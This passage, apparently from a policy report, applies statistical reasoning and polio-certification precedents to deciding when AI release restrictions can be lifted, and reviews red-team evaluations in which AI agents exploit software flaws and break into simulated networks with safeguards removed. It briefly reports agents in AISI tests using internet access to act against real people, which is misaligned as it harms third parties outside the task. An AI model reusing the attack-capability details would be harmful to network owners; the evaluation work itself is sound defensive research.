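| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

A decision-maker might tolerate at most one catastrophic attack in 1,000 years. To show from the record alone that the rate is below that, officials would need about 3,000 years without a recorded attack if they would detect any that occurred, or 12,000 if they would detect only one in four.

T is also shorter than it looks, because it covers only the time that potential attackers have had the capability. If a model came out six months ago, T is half a year, no matter how long the police have kept records. With d at 0.25, the limit is then 24 attacks a year.

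Counting each target separately doesn't lower the limit for the country either. A country with 10,000 water utilities and no successful attack in two years has 20,000 utility-years without one, which puts the upper limit at 0.00015 successful attacks per utility per year. Across all 10,000 utilities, that is 1.5 a year, the same limit that two years without an attack gives for the country as a whole.

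#### The probability of noticing

The value of d depends heavily on the kind of event officials are counting. Doctors will notice an epidemic that kills thousands, but somebody also has to establish that it was deliberate and that AI played a part. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Failed attacks are much easier to miss. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill because the cult had used a harmless strain. The police learned that the spray was anthrax only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An attacker can also get into a system and do nothing for a while. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure operators'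 networks for at least five years. The group had caused no blackouts, so counting blackouts would not have revealed the intrusion.

The earlier steps of an attack are more common than completed attacks, so their absence is more informative. Suppose the police record no attempt to obtain a dangerous pathogen for two years, and would have noticed one attempt in four. There could still be up to six attempts a year. If other evidence shows that only one attempt in 50 leads to a successful attack, the limit on successful attacks is 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. Counting only successful attacks, with the same chance of noticing each one, would give a limit of six a year. The limit of 0.12 is still 120 times the tolerance of one in 1,000 years, and it depends on the one-in-50 figure, which a capable AI model might raise.

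### What software engineers concluded about failure-free running

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether running a program and watching for failures could show that it met aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. The limit is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

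They treated the question in Bayesian terms, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge at all, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, the observer must first watch a billion clean hours, which is about 114,000 years. Applied to attacks, the same formula says that after two clean years with perfect detection, the chance of a clean third year is only two in three.

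That forecast is probably too gloomy, because people who study attacks don't start from complete ignorance. The paper's general formula includes prior knowledge:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Roughly, the observer starts as if they had already seen *a* events in *b* years. Suppose analysts count two attacks of the relevant kind in the 50 years before AI models could help an attacker. Before any new evidence, the chance of a year without an attack is (50/51)², or 96.1 percent. After two years without an attack while the model is in circulation, it is (52/53)², or 96.3 percent. Nearly all the confidence comes from the 50 earlier years. The argument therefore depends on whether attackers who never had the model are a good guide to attackers who do, and the two sides of a dispute about a threshold are likely to disagree about that.

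Another source of confidence that Littlewood and Strigini considered is the track record of the people and methods behind a product. If all n earlier projects succeeded, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure. A developer that had lifted ten restrictions without a disaster could claim about 92 percent confidence that lifting the eleventh would not cause one, but only if the eleventh capability resembled the others.

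Another source of confidence is layers of protection. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version's mistake doesn't matter if the others are right. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Defences against attack probably have the same weakness. Suppose customer checks stop 90 percent of would-be attackers and police surveillance catches 90 percent. If the two worked independently, only 1 percent would get past both. The real share is probably higher, because someone careful enough to fool the first is more likely than average to evade the second.

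Combining all this evidence properly raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude the strictest requirements demand. Safety engineers have largely accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Even a good record over long use by many customers can mislead. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

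### Why a clean record under restriction proves less

The two researchers also warned that a reliability figure applies to a product in one environment. At the time, engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another. A restricted model is in an unusually safe environment because the developer has chosen its users.

Anterola and colleagues had to guess what fraction of the harm under open access would occur under vetted access. If f is the same fraction for attacks, the rule of three can be extended to give an upper limit of 3 / (f × d × T) attacks a year under open access. With f at 5 percent, d at 25 percent and T at two incident-free years, the limit is 120 attacks a year.

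A period without incidents also can't show whether the vetting scheme kept dangerous customers out or the model was never dangerous. The number of suspicious applicants the scheme turned away would be better evidence on that point.

### How health officials certify that a disease is gone

Public health officials have long experience judging whether an absence of reported cases means a disease is gone. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept searching for two more years, and in December 1979 independent experts certified that the disease was gone. Searching worked well for smallpox because almost everyone infected developed a conspicuous rash, which made d high.

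Polio is much harder. Fewer than 1 percent of infections cause paralysis and most cause few or no symptoms, according to WHO's *Global guidance for conducting acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* (2026). Before the commission responsible can certify that wild poliovirus is eradicated, three conditions must hold:

- Nobody has detected wild virus spreading in any population for at least two years.
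- Surveillance around the world is adequate.
- Laboratories and vaccine factories that keep wild virus hold it securely.

The second condition is the most useful for AI because officials can test it without finding any polio. Acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, has other causes, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. These cases keep occurring after polio has gone, so a working surveillance system will find them. *Surveillance Indicators*, from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, sets a minimum of one non-polio case detected a year for every 100,000 children under 15, or two in regions where polio is endemic. At least 80 percent of expected reports, including reports of no cases, must also arrive on time.

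A country with ten million children under 15 should find at least 100 cases of paralysis a year that turn out not to be polio. If it finds only 20 and none is polio, officials can't conclude much about whether polio is present, because they have probably missed most cases of paralysis, whatever the cause.

Until 2022 the waiting period was three years. The commission had borrowed the idea from smallpox and lengthened the period to allow for infections without paralysis. GPEI's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission* (2022) acknowledges that there was "little scientific basis" for that number. Three groups of modellers, working separately, found that a shorter wait could be justified if surveillance was good enough. The commission replaced the fixed period with a flexible one of at least two years, with reviews about every six months. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification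 criteria* explains that this was possible partly because many countries now test sewage for the virus. As in the formula 3/(d × T), a higher d allows a shorter T.

A period without cases is stronger evidence that a virus is gone than the formula alone implies, because a virus has to keep infecting people to survive. Suppose one infection in 200 causes paralysis. If the virus infected 1,000 people, the chance that none would be paralysed is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or 0.7 percent. A long period without paralysis, under good surveillance, therefore suggests that the virus has stopped spreading. GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2025) cites an estimate that after five years without cases, the probability of undetected spread falls to between 0.1 and 1 percent.

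#### Cases that came back

A regional commission certified Africa free of wild polio in August 2020. In 2021 the virus paralysed a child in Malawi, and a case in Mozambique followed in 2022. Genetic evidence pointed to a single importation, which GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) traces to Pakistan. Malawi, Mozambique and their neighbours had to plan vaccination rounds for more than 30 million children, and officials did not close the outbreak until 2024. The commission still considers the certification correct, because the virus had stopped spreading within Africa at the time. A certificate describes conditions on one date and no longer holds if someone reintroduces the danger from a place where it persisted.

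The programme's recent difficulties also show how easily missing data can produce a zero. By late 2025 countries had reported 40 cases of wild polio that year, down from 99 in 2024, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. But the closure of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan in October had stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Islamabad, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to untested samples. GPEI (2024) had planned to certify eradication by the end of 2027, but the commission now says 2029 at the earliest.

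Laboratories can also detect past failures of surveillance. If a newly found virus is genetically very different from every known sample, it must have been spreading unnoticed for a long time. Polio workers call these orphan viruses, and GPEI reports 204 of them in Africa between 2022 and November 2025, mostly in Nigeria and Chad. Investigators of cyberattacks can make a similar check. If newly discovered intrusions are three years old on average, d over a short record is low, and two recent years without a known intrusion are weak evidence that none occurred.

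#### Removing a safeguard after certification

Polio also provides a close parallel to lifting a restriction. In September 2015 the commission confirmed that type 2 wild poliovirus, last seen in 1999, was extinct. In April 2016 countries stopped using the part of the oral vaccine that protected against it, because the vaccine contains live, weakened virus that can occasionally mutate and spread among people who aren't immune. But some of this vaccine-derived virus was still circulating, and without the vaccine more children were susceptible to it each year. In the first year, the number of new strains was at the high end of what models had predicted. Between 2016 and June 2022, 42 countries reported outbreaks, and in 2024 there were 448 cases.

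The certificate was right about the wild virus, but it did not cover what would happen after children stopped receiving the vaccine, and the record supporting it came from years when they still received it. GPEI has set stricter conditions for withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine. Commissions must first certify that wild type 1 is eradicated and that vaccine-derived type 2 is eliminated, and there must have been no persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 1 or 3 in the previous 24 months. Officials have also identified 46 countries for extra vaccination campaigns, which could begin in 2028, three years before the withdrawal, if everything goes to plan. A regulator who copied this approach would require defenders to strengthen their systems before the restriction ended, rather than rely on the clean record alone.

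### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike a virus, an attacker can find out where surveillance is weak. If officials announce that they will raise a threshold after two quiet years, a patient group can wait. The rule of three also assumes a constant rate of attack, but lifting a restriction may change that rate. A virus that has stopped spreading can return only from a stock that somebody kept, whereas new people with a grievance and access to a model will keep appearing, so AI attacks have no equivalent of the last case.

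When polio officials plan for the period after eradication, they do not treat the absence of cases as proof that the risk has ended. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative lists deliberate release as a risk, and cites research from 2002 in which scientists made infectious poliovirus by chemical synthesis, without a natural sample. It rates the virus as a poor weapon today but warns that the consequences of a release could become very serious as immunity fades. The virus has also escaped by accident. In 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated live virus into the sewers. In October 2025, 71 facilities in 21 countries still held poliovirus, and only three had full certification for containing it, although all are supposed to have it by the end of 2026.

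The test of surveillance carries over to AI if officials can find an equivalent of the unrelated paralysis cases. For biological attacks, natural outbreaks of unusual diseases might serve. A health service that rarely reports natural anthrax or botulism in an area where they occur would probably miss a deliberate case too. For attacks on infrastructure, a regulator could stage harmless intrusions and count how many the operators report.

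Staged tests give a rough estimate of d, the share of attacks that operators report. If operators report 10 of 40 staged intrusions, the estimate is 25 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from about 13 to 41 percent. At the low end, two years without a reported attack would be consistent with up to almost 12 attacks a year instead of six. Real attackers may also be harder to notice, because staged intrusions resemble the attacks that testers thought of.

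### What officials can measure for biological harm

No feasible period without an attack could show that a biological catastrophe is rare enough, so the case for adequate defence has to rest partly on how well a country would cope with one. Measures of readiness mostly help estimate the loss per successful attack, the last term in the formula for expected harm. They can be tested on natural outbreaks, which happen every year.

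Speed of detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, they multiply 32-fold during the 35 days a laboratory result can take. A common target, known as 7-1-7, gives health services seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to begin the response. For polio, countries should have a final result within 35 days of a patient's paralysis or the collection of a sewage sample, or within 46 days if they lack a full laboratory of their own. Even with a dedicated laboratory network and established tests, only three of 19 priority countries where poliovirus was spreading in 2025 met that target, according to GPEI. Shipping samples abroad was a major cause of delay, and newly accredited laboratories in Nigeria and Uganda have begun to shorten it. A threshold review could track a figure like this one from year to year. For a new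 pathogen, the delay would also include the time needed to develop a test.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. An international secretariat reports on the mission's progress every year.

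Recent outbreaks give some evidence of what preparation can achieve. Rwanda began giving people an experimental vaccine nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024. Uganda started a vaccine trial four days after it declared an outbreak of the Sudan species of Ebola in January 2025. In both cases, scientists had already developed the vaccine and stored doses, so these times show readiness only for known viruses. Neither outbreak was large enough to show how well its vaccine worked.

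Meeting the 100-day target would not be enough on its own. An outbreak of 100 infections that doubled every week would reach two million in 100 days if nothing slowed it. The vaccine also has to reach people, much as a software patch has to be installed. In the African region in 2024, about 77 percent of infants received a first dose of injected polio vaccine but only 48 percent received the second, although the vaccine and the system for delivering it have existed for years.

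Exercises test whether people can carry out a plan. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and its report concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe one. This bad result was useful evidence, but a good one would have been harder to interpret, because the organisers choose the scenario and participants usually know that the exercise is coming. An exercise can also test the wrong scenario. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans had centred on influenza.

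The choice of scenario matters even more for a deliberate attack, because the attacker can choose it too. Someone using an AI model to plan an attack could ask it which pathogens have no stockpiled vaccine. A regulator who cites readiness as a reason to raise a threshold should therefore judge readiness against the worst pathogen the model could realistically help someone obtain, not against an average over the diseases countries have prepared for.

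## Attack tests on hardened targets

Exercise Cygnus tested a plan against a scenario on paper. An attack test goes further, because testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission and record how often they succeed. This can give a direct estimate of an attack's chance of success before a restriction ends, but the estimate applies only to the attacker and targets that the testers chose.

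### Testing a model and testing a defence

Most published attack tests measure models by running one after another against the same targets, so a rising score means that models are getting better at attacking. To measure defences, testers have to keep the attacker fixed, at the level of ability that the proposed threshold would allow in a released model, and vary the target.

Suppose a model breaks into 8 of 10 copies of an ordinary company network. After the testers install the recommended protections, the same model breaks into 1 of 10. That is good evidence that the protections work against this model. If a newer model then breaks into 6 of the 10 hardened copies, the earlier result is still valid for the older model, but it doesn't justify releasing the newer one.

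Officials can compare attack test results across years only if the attacking model stays the same. A company can update or retire a model it hosts, so an open-weight model makes a better fixed attacker because testers can keep their own copy.

### Protections switched off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) came close to this design for software flaws. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel, and in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each task gave an AI agent a known flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn them into a working attack. The researchers first ran the tasks without standard protections, such as randomizing the memory addresses where a program keeps its code and data. They then turned the protections on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved.

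| Model | Solved, protections off | Solved again, protections on | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| Four other models, combined | 38 | 0 | 100% |

The same protections stopped every attack the weaker models had built and 71 percent of those Mythos Preview had built. A regulator who tested the protections against GPT-5.4 would expect about 6 percent of attacks to survive. If the threshold then rose far enough to allow the release of Mythos Preview, the actual share would be about five times as high, at 29 percent.

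The share stopped is probably somewhat too high, because each model had one attempt at each task. Models don't succeed every time, so Mythos Preview would have failed some of its 157 tasks on a second run even with the protections off. If it had repeated only 80 percent of them, or 126, the protections would have stopped 64 percent. Running the tasks again without protections would show how many it repeats.

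The success counts are also too low because Wang and colleagues counted an attack only if it used the flaw named in the task, whereas a criminal could use any flaw that worked. Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw on 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 90.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8 with its protections on throughout. It graded each run on a 16-step scale, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44 percent. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main test.

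In ExploitGym, the same model solved only 17 of 185 V8 tasks with protections on, or 9 percent. The two tests used different flaws and different rules. Lee and Brumley showed the agent the patch, which points to the faulty lines, while Wang and colleagues withheld it. Lee and Brumley also counted the best of three runs, and limited each run to 300 rounds of thinking and acting, rather than to two hours. Both 9 percent and 44 percent are therefore real results for Mythos Preview against V8 with its protections on.

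Both tests used flaws that already have patches, so they measure the danger to people who haven't installed the update. They also attacked V8 by itself. Chrome runs V8 inside a further sandbox, which an attacker would have to escape as well.

### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation usually requires exploiting more than one flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to attack, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

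Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once and reached step 17 on average.

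| Model | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The ranges in the last column, calculated from the counts, overlap heavily. Ten attempts can show that a model is able to finish, but they are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview is twice as good as the old one. Ten failures would not show that a network is safe, because they are consistent with a success rate of almost a third.

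AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", includes equipment that runs industrial plants. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range provides much evidence about defences. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, and starts the model inside them. There are no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

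#### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of its protections: single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The builders did not deliberately include a route in. The model had no login, and its task was to gain administrative control of the research section.

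AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. With 12 successes out of 12, the true success rate on this network is very probably above 75 percent. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

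Several of the network's defences were missing or weak. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The patches dated from before September 2026, there was no security team, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies use. An error in a router's settings also let the models pass as if they were already inside the network. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' abilities, because more money, better tools or a human assistant could only have helped them, but it is less fair to the defences, since a patched and monitored network might have stopped them.

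The NCSC also says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are as useful for a threshold decision as the successes of the newer models. Sol's failures are some evidence that a network like this one can withstand a model at that level, at the budget AISI allowed. The newer models' successes show that these protections are not enough to justify releasing a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra without restrictions.

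### How the design changes the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Wang and colleagues used programmes that remove OpenAI's and Anthropic's content filters for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's filters back, every GPT-5.5 attack using the standard instructions failed, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. Testing without safeguards is right if the proposal is to drop them or to publish the weights. If a developer only wants to stop vetting its customers, it is fairer to leave the filters on and let testers try to defeat them.

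Some refusals come from the model's training and remain when the filters are removed. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 trials and leaves those trials out of the model's success rate. Counting them as failures would have made the targets look safer.

Testing with weak tools also makes a defence look stronger than it is. In ExploitBench's main test, GPT-5.5 never ran its own code on V8. With OpenAI's coding tool, it did so on one flaw, for about $18. When Lee and Brumley sent the models reminders during a run, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached an important intermediate stage rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8. Testers who try only one set-up per model could therefore underestimate an attacker who tries several.

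Safety precautions can also limit the tools. AISI used to give some agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents used that access to act against real people in a few runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. That was sensible, but a criminal's agent could look things up online.

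**Number of attempts.** Liu and colleagues gave six AI systems a foothold in eight simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 achieved 31.7 percent of the objectives in an average run, and 43.9 percent in at least one of its three runs. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time and the attacker makes five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

**Defenders and alarms.** That calculation assumes that the attacker can fail without consequence. Suppose instead that 30 percent of attempts succeed, 50 percent set off an alarm that locks the attacker out for good, and 20 percent fail unnoticed and can be repeated. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 percent. A network that looks nearly defenceless in a test without alarms might stop most attackers in practice, provided somebody responds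 to the alarm.

Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange have anti-virus software or decoy machines, and in a few a simulated defender reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. When anti-virus software deleted an agent's file, the agent could often alter the file and quickly regain its foothold. But the agents repeatedly fell for the decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. The networks also differ in size, layout and the skills they require, so comparing networks that have a defender with networks that don't doesn't show how much the defender helped. Measuring that would take two copies of the same network, one with a defender and one without.

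A test that begins inside the network doesn't measure how hard it is to get in. If only one attacker in ten can get in, a 100 percent success rate from inside becomes 10 percent overall. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both inside and outside the network. A test can also stop too early. Zero Energy ended when the model had an administrator's credentials, before it had stolen or damaged anything. A bank or hospital might still limit the loss at that point.

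### Success against money spent

An agent that fails with a $100 budget may succeed with $10,000, so a success rate means little without the budget. AISI found that models were still making progress on "The Last Ones" when they reached the 100-million-token limit. Wang and colleagues extended their time limit to six hours for two models. Opus 4.6 stopped finding new solutions after about half an hour, having found roughly 15, while Mythos Preview was still finding them at the end.

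Testers can plot the share of successful attacks against the money spent.

| Spent per target | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 39% | 5% |

Company A has many weaknesses that are expensive to find. Company B has a small chance of one obvious mistake and is otherwise solid. A test with a $100 budget would make A look ten times safer than B, although A is far more exposed to anyone willing to spend $10,000. Someone who wants to raise the threshold should hope to find a flat curve like B's, where the chance of a successful attack barely rises with spending.

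The figures for Company A come from the formula

**chance of success = 1 − e^(−B/c)**

where B is the budget and c is the average spending per success, here $20,000. The formula assumes that each extra dollar is as useful as the last. On that assumption, the rule of three from the previous section also works for money. If ten runs at $100 each all fail, the testers have spent $1,000 without a success, so the data can't rule out three successes per $1,000, or 30 for every $10,000. Those ten failures say almost nothing about a $10,000 attack. To show that such an attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, testers would need to fail 60 times at $10,000 each, which would cost $600,000.

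Extrapolating from short tests is especially risky when an attack needs many sequential steps. On the flaws where Mythos Preview reached the top of ExploitBench's scale, it usually finished between its 110th and 200th round. A test that stopped after 100 rounds would have found almost nothing, and the testers might have concluded that V8 was secure.

The price of an attack also changes. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, 61 percent less. One run by the newer model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If the price of an attack halved every six months, one that costs $10,000 today would cost $625 in two years. A regulator who thinks criminals would spend $1,000 on a target and wants a decision that holds for two years should therefore look at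 the success rate of attacks that cost $16,000 today.

These prices cover only the model. An attacker also has to set it up, find a way in and turn the result into money, and those costs may fall more slowly. The $168 median also comes from a network that the model breaks into every time, whereas on harder targets an attacker would pay for many failed attempts too. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average. The 120 tasks it solved cost about $23 each, but dividing the total cost of all tasks by those 120 gives roughly $260 per success.

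### Which targets to attack

The two Astra models' 23 successful runs on Zero Energy were all against one network, so they can't be used to estimate how many companies are vulnerable. The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided. To estimate what share are vulnerable, testers would have to attack a random sample of real organisations.

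Suppose testers draw 60 companies at random from a national register, attack each with the same model and budget, and get into none. If 5 percent of all companies were vulnerable, the chance of drawing no vulnerable ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. The testers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of companies are vulnerable. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they would need to attack about 300 companies and get into none.

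If testers instead choose 60 companies known for excellent security, the same clean result is not evidence about the security of other companies. Firefox's maker has a paid security staff and fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, so Firefox's security is a poor guide to that of a dental practice's booking system. Even a random sample can miss a group that matters. Few companies are hospitals, so a national sample of 60 might well contain none. Testers who want to know about hospitals need to draw a separate sample of 60 hospitals.

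Three further problems can weaken the result:

- **Refusals.** Testers need the owner's consent. If they draw 100 companies, 60 agree and all 60 hold, the limit of 5 percent applies only to companies that would agree. In the worst case, all of the others are vulnerable, and the national share could be as high as 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100%, or 43 percent.
- **Missed weaknesses.** If the model gets into only half of the companies that a determined attacker with the same model could break into, the limit doubles to 10 percent.
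- **Shared products.** Many companies use the same remote-access software. If somebody finds a new flaw in it, companies that passed on Monday may all be vulnerable on Tuesday.

Tests on real systems can find flaws that builders of simulations don't think of. AISI had several models attack a trial version of its own cloud platform. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, by combining five steps that the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI knows more about AI attacks than nearly any other organisation, so the result is a bad sign for companies that know less, although a test of one platform can't show how common such gaps are.

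### Tests on banks and their staff

Banks already undergo attack tests with live defenders. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, one team of specialists studies who would attack the bank and how, and another team imitates those attackers on the bank's working systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff react as they would to a real intrusion. In TIBER-EU, the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial institutions that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years.

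These tests have the defenders and alarms that AISI's ranges lack, but regulators designed them to help each bank improve, and there is no pass or fail grade. The banks tested are mostly large ones whose collapse would endanger the financial system, each test is different, and the detailed results are confidential. A regulator could make the tests more useful for a threshold decision by including a standard attack, with the same model and budget, in every test and publishing how many banks stopped it.

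Experiments with fake phishing emails show how much the choice of attack can change the result. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten such emails over eight months to more than 19,500 staff at a Californian hospital system (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Trained staff were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for them. The content of the email made a much larger difference. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a link about an Outlook password, but nearly 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. A bank that tested its staff only with the password email could therefore report a very low failure rate even if it had not trained them.

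AI can also write convincing emails. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote personalised emails by itself got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as human experts, while ordinary spam got 12 percent. The volunteers were few and had agreed to take part in a study, so the comparison between the three groups is more reliable than the percentages.

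#### Can people or software recognise a cloned voice?

In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) played clips to 529 people, who spotted the artificial ones 73 percent of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used newer commercial voice clones, which listeners identified as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. When listeners heard a clone next to a recording of the real person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time.

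In another 2025 study, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58 percent of cloned voices and 62 percent of real ones to be human, so they could hardly tell the two apart. A bank clerk would probably do worse, because people in a laboratory know that some of the voices are fake, and they aren't listening over a poor phone line to somebody who says the payment is urgent.

Software does better in the laboratory, but its performance often drops sharply on recordings from elsewhere. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real, the audio detectors scored 48 percent lower than on older research collections. Detectors are tuned to the voice models available to their makers, so a test for a threshold decision should use clones made with the model being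 considered for release.

False alarms can also make a good detector unusable. Suppose a bank receives a million calls a month, of which ten use a cloned voice. Software that catches 90 percent of clones and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine callers would catch nine fraudsters and flag about 10,000 genuine customers. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. This problem doesn't show up in tests that use equal numbers of real and fake clips.

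A rule that staff must call back before releasing money can work even if nobody notices that the caller's voice is fake, so recognition rates are weak evidence of how well it protects the banks that follow it. A better test is to phone a random sample of payment offices, with the bank's permission, using a clone of a manager's voice, and count how many release the money without calling back. Human impersonators should make some of the calls so that testers can measure how much the cloning adds. Only the first call to each office is a fair test, because staff who have caught one fake manager will be on guard for the next.

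## How delays make the evidence out of date

A regulator who phones payment offices with a cloned voice in January learns how many withstood the clones available that month. If the decision on the threshold comes in October, criminals may by then have better clones, or the same ones for much less money. The other indicators can also go out of date before a decision, and some figures are already old when published.

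### How old each kind of evidence is

The FBI published its report on online crime in 2024 on 23 April 2025. The losses it covered were then roughly four to 16 months old, with an average of about ten. The report remained the newest edition for another year, so an official who relied on it in March 2026 was using data that was about 21 months old on average.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is even slower. Interviewers ask about the past twelve months, and ONS combines a year of interviews. The figures for the year to June 2026 therefore include some frauds from the summer of 2024, and the average fraud happened around June 2025. ONS usually takes about four months to publish the figures, so the average fraud is about 16 months old by then.

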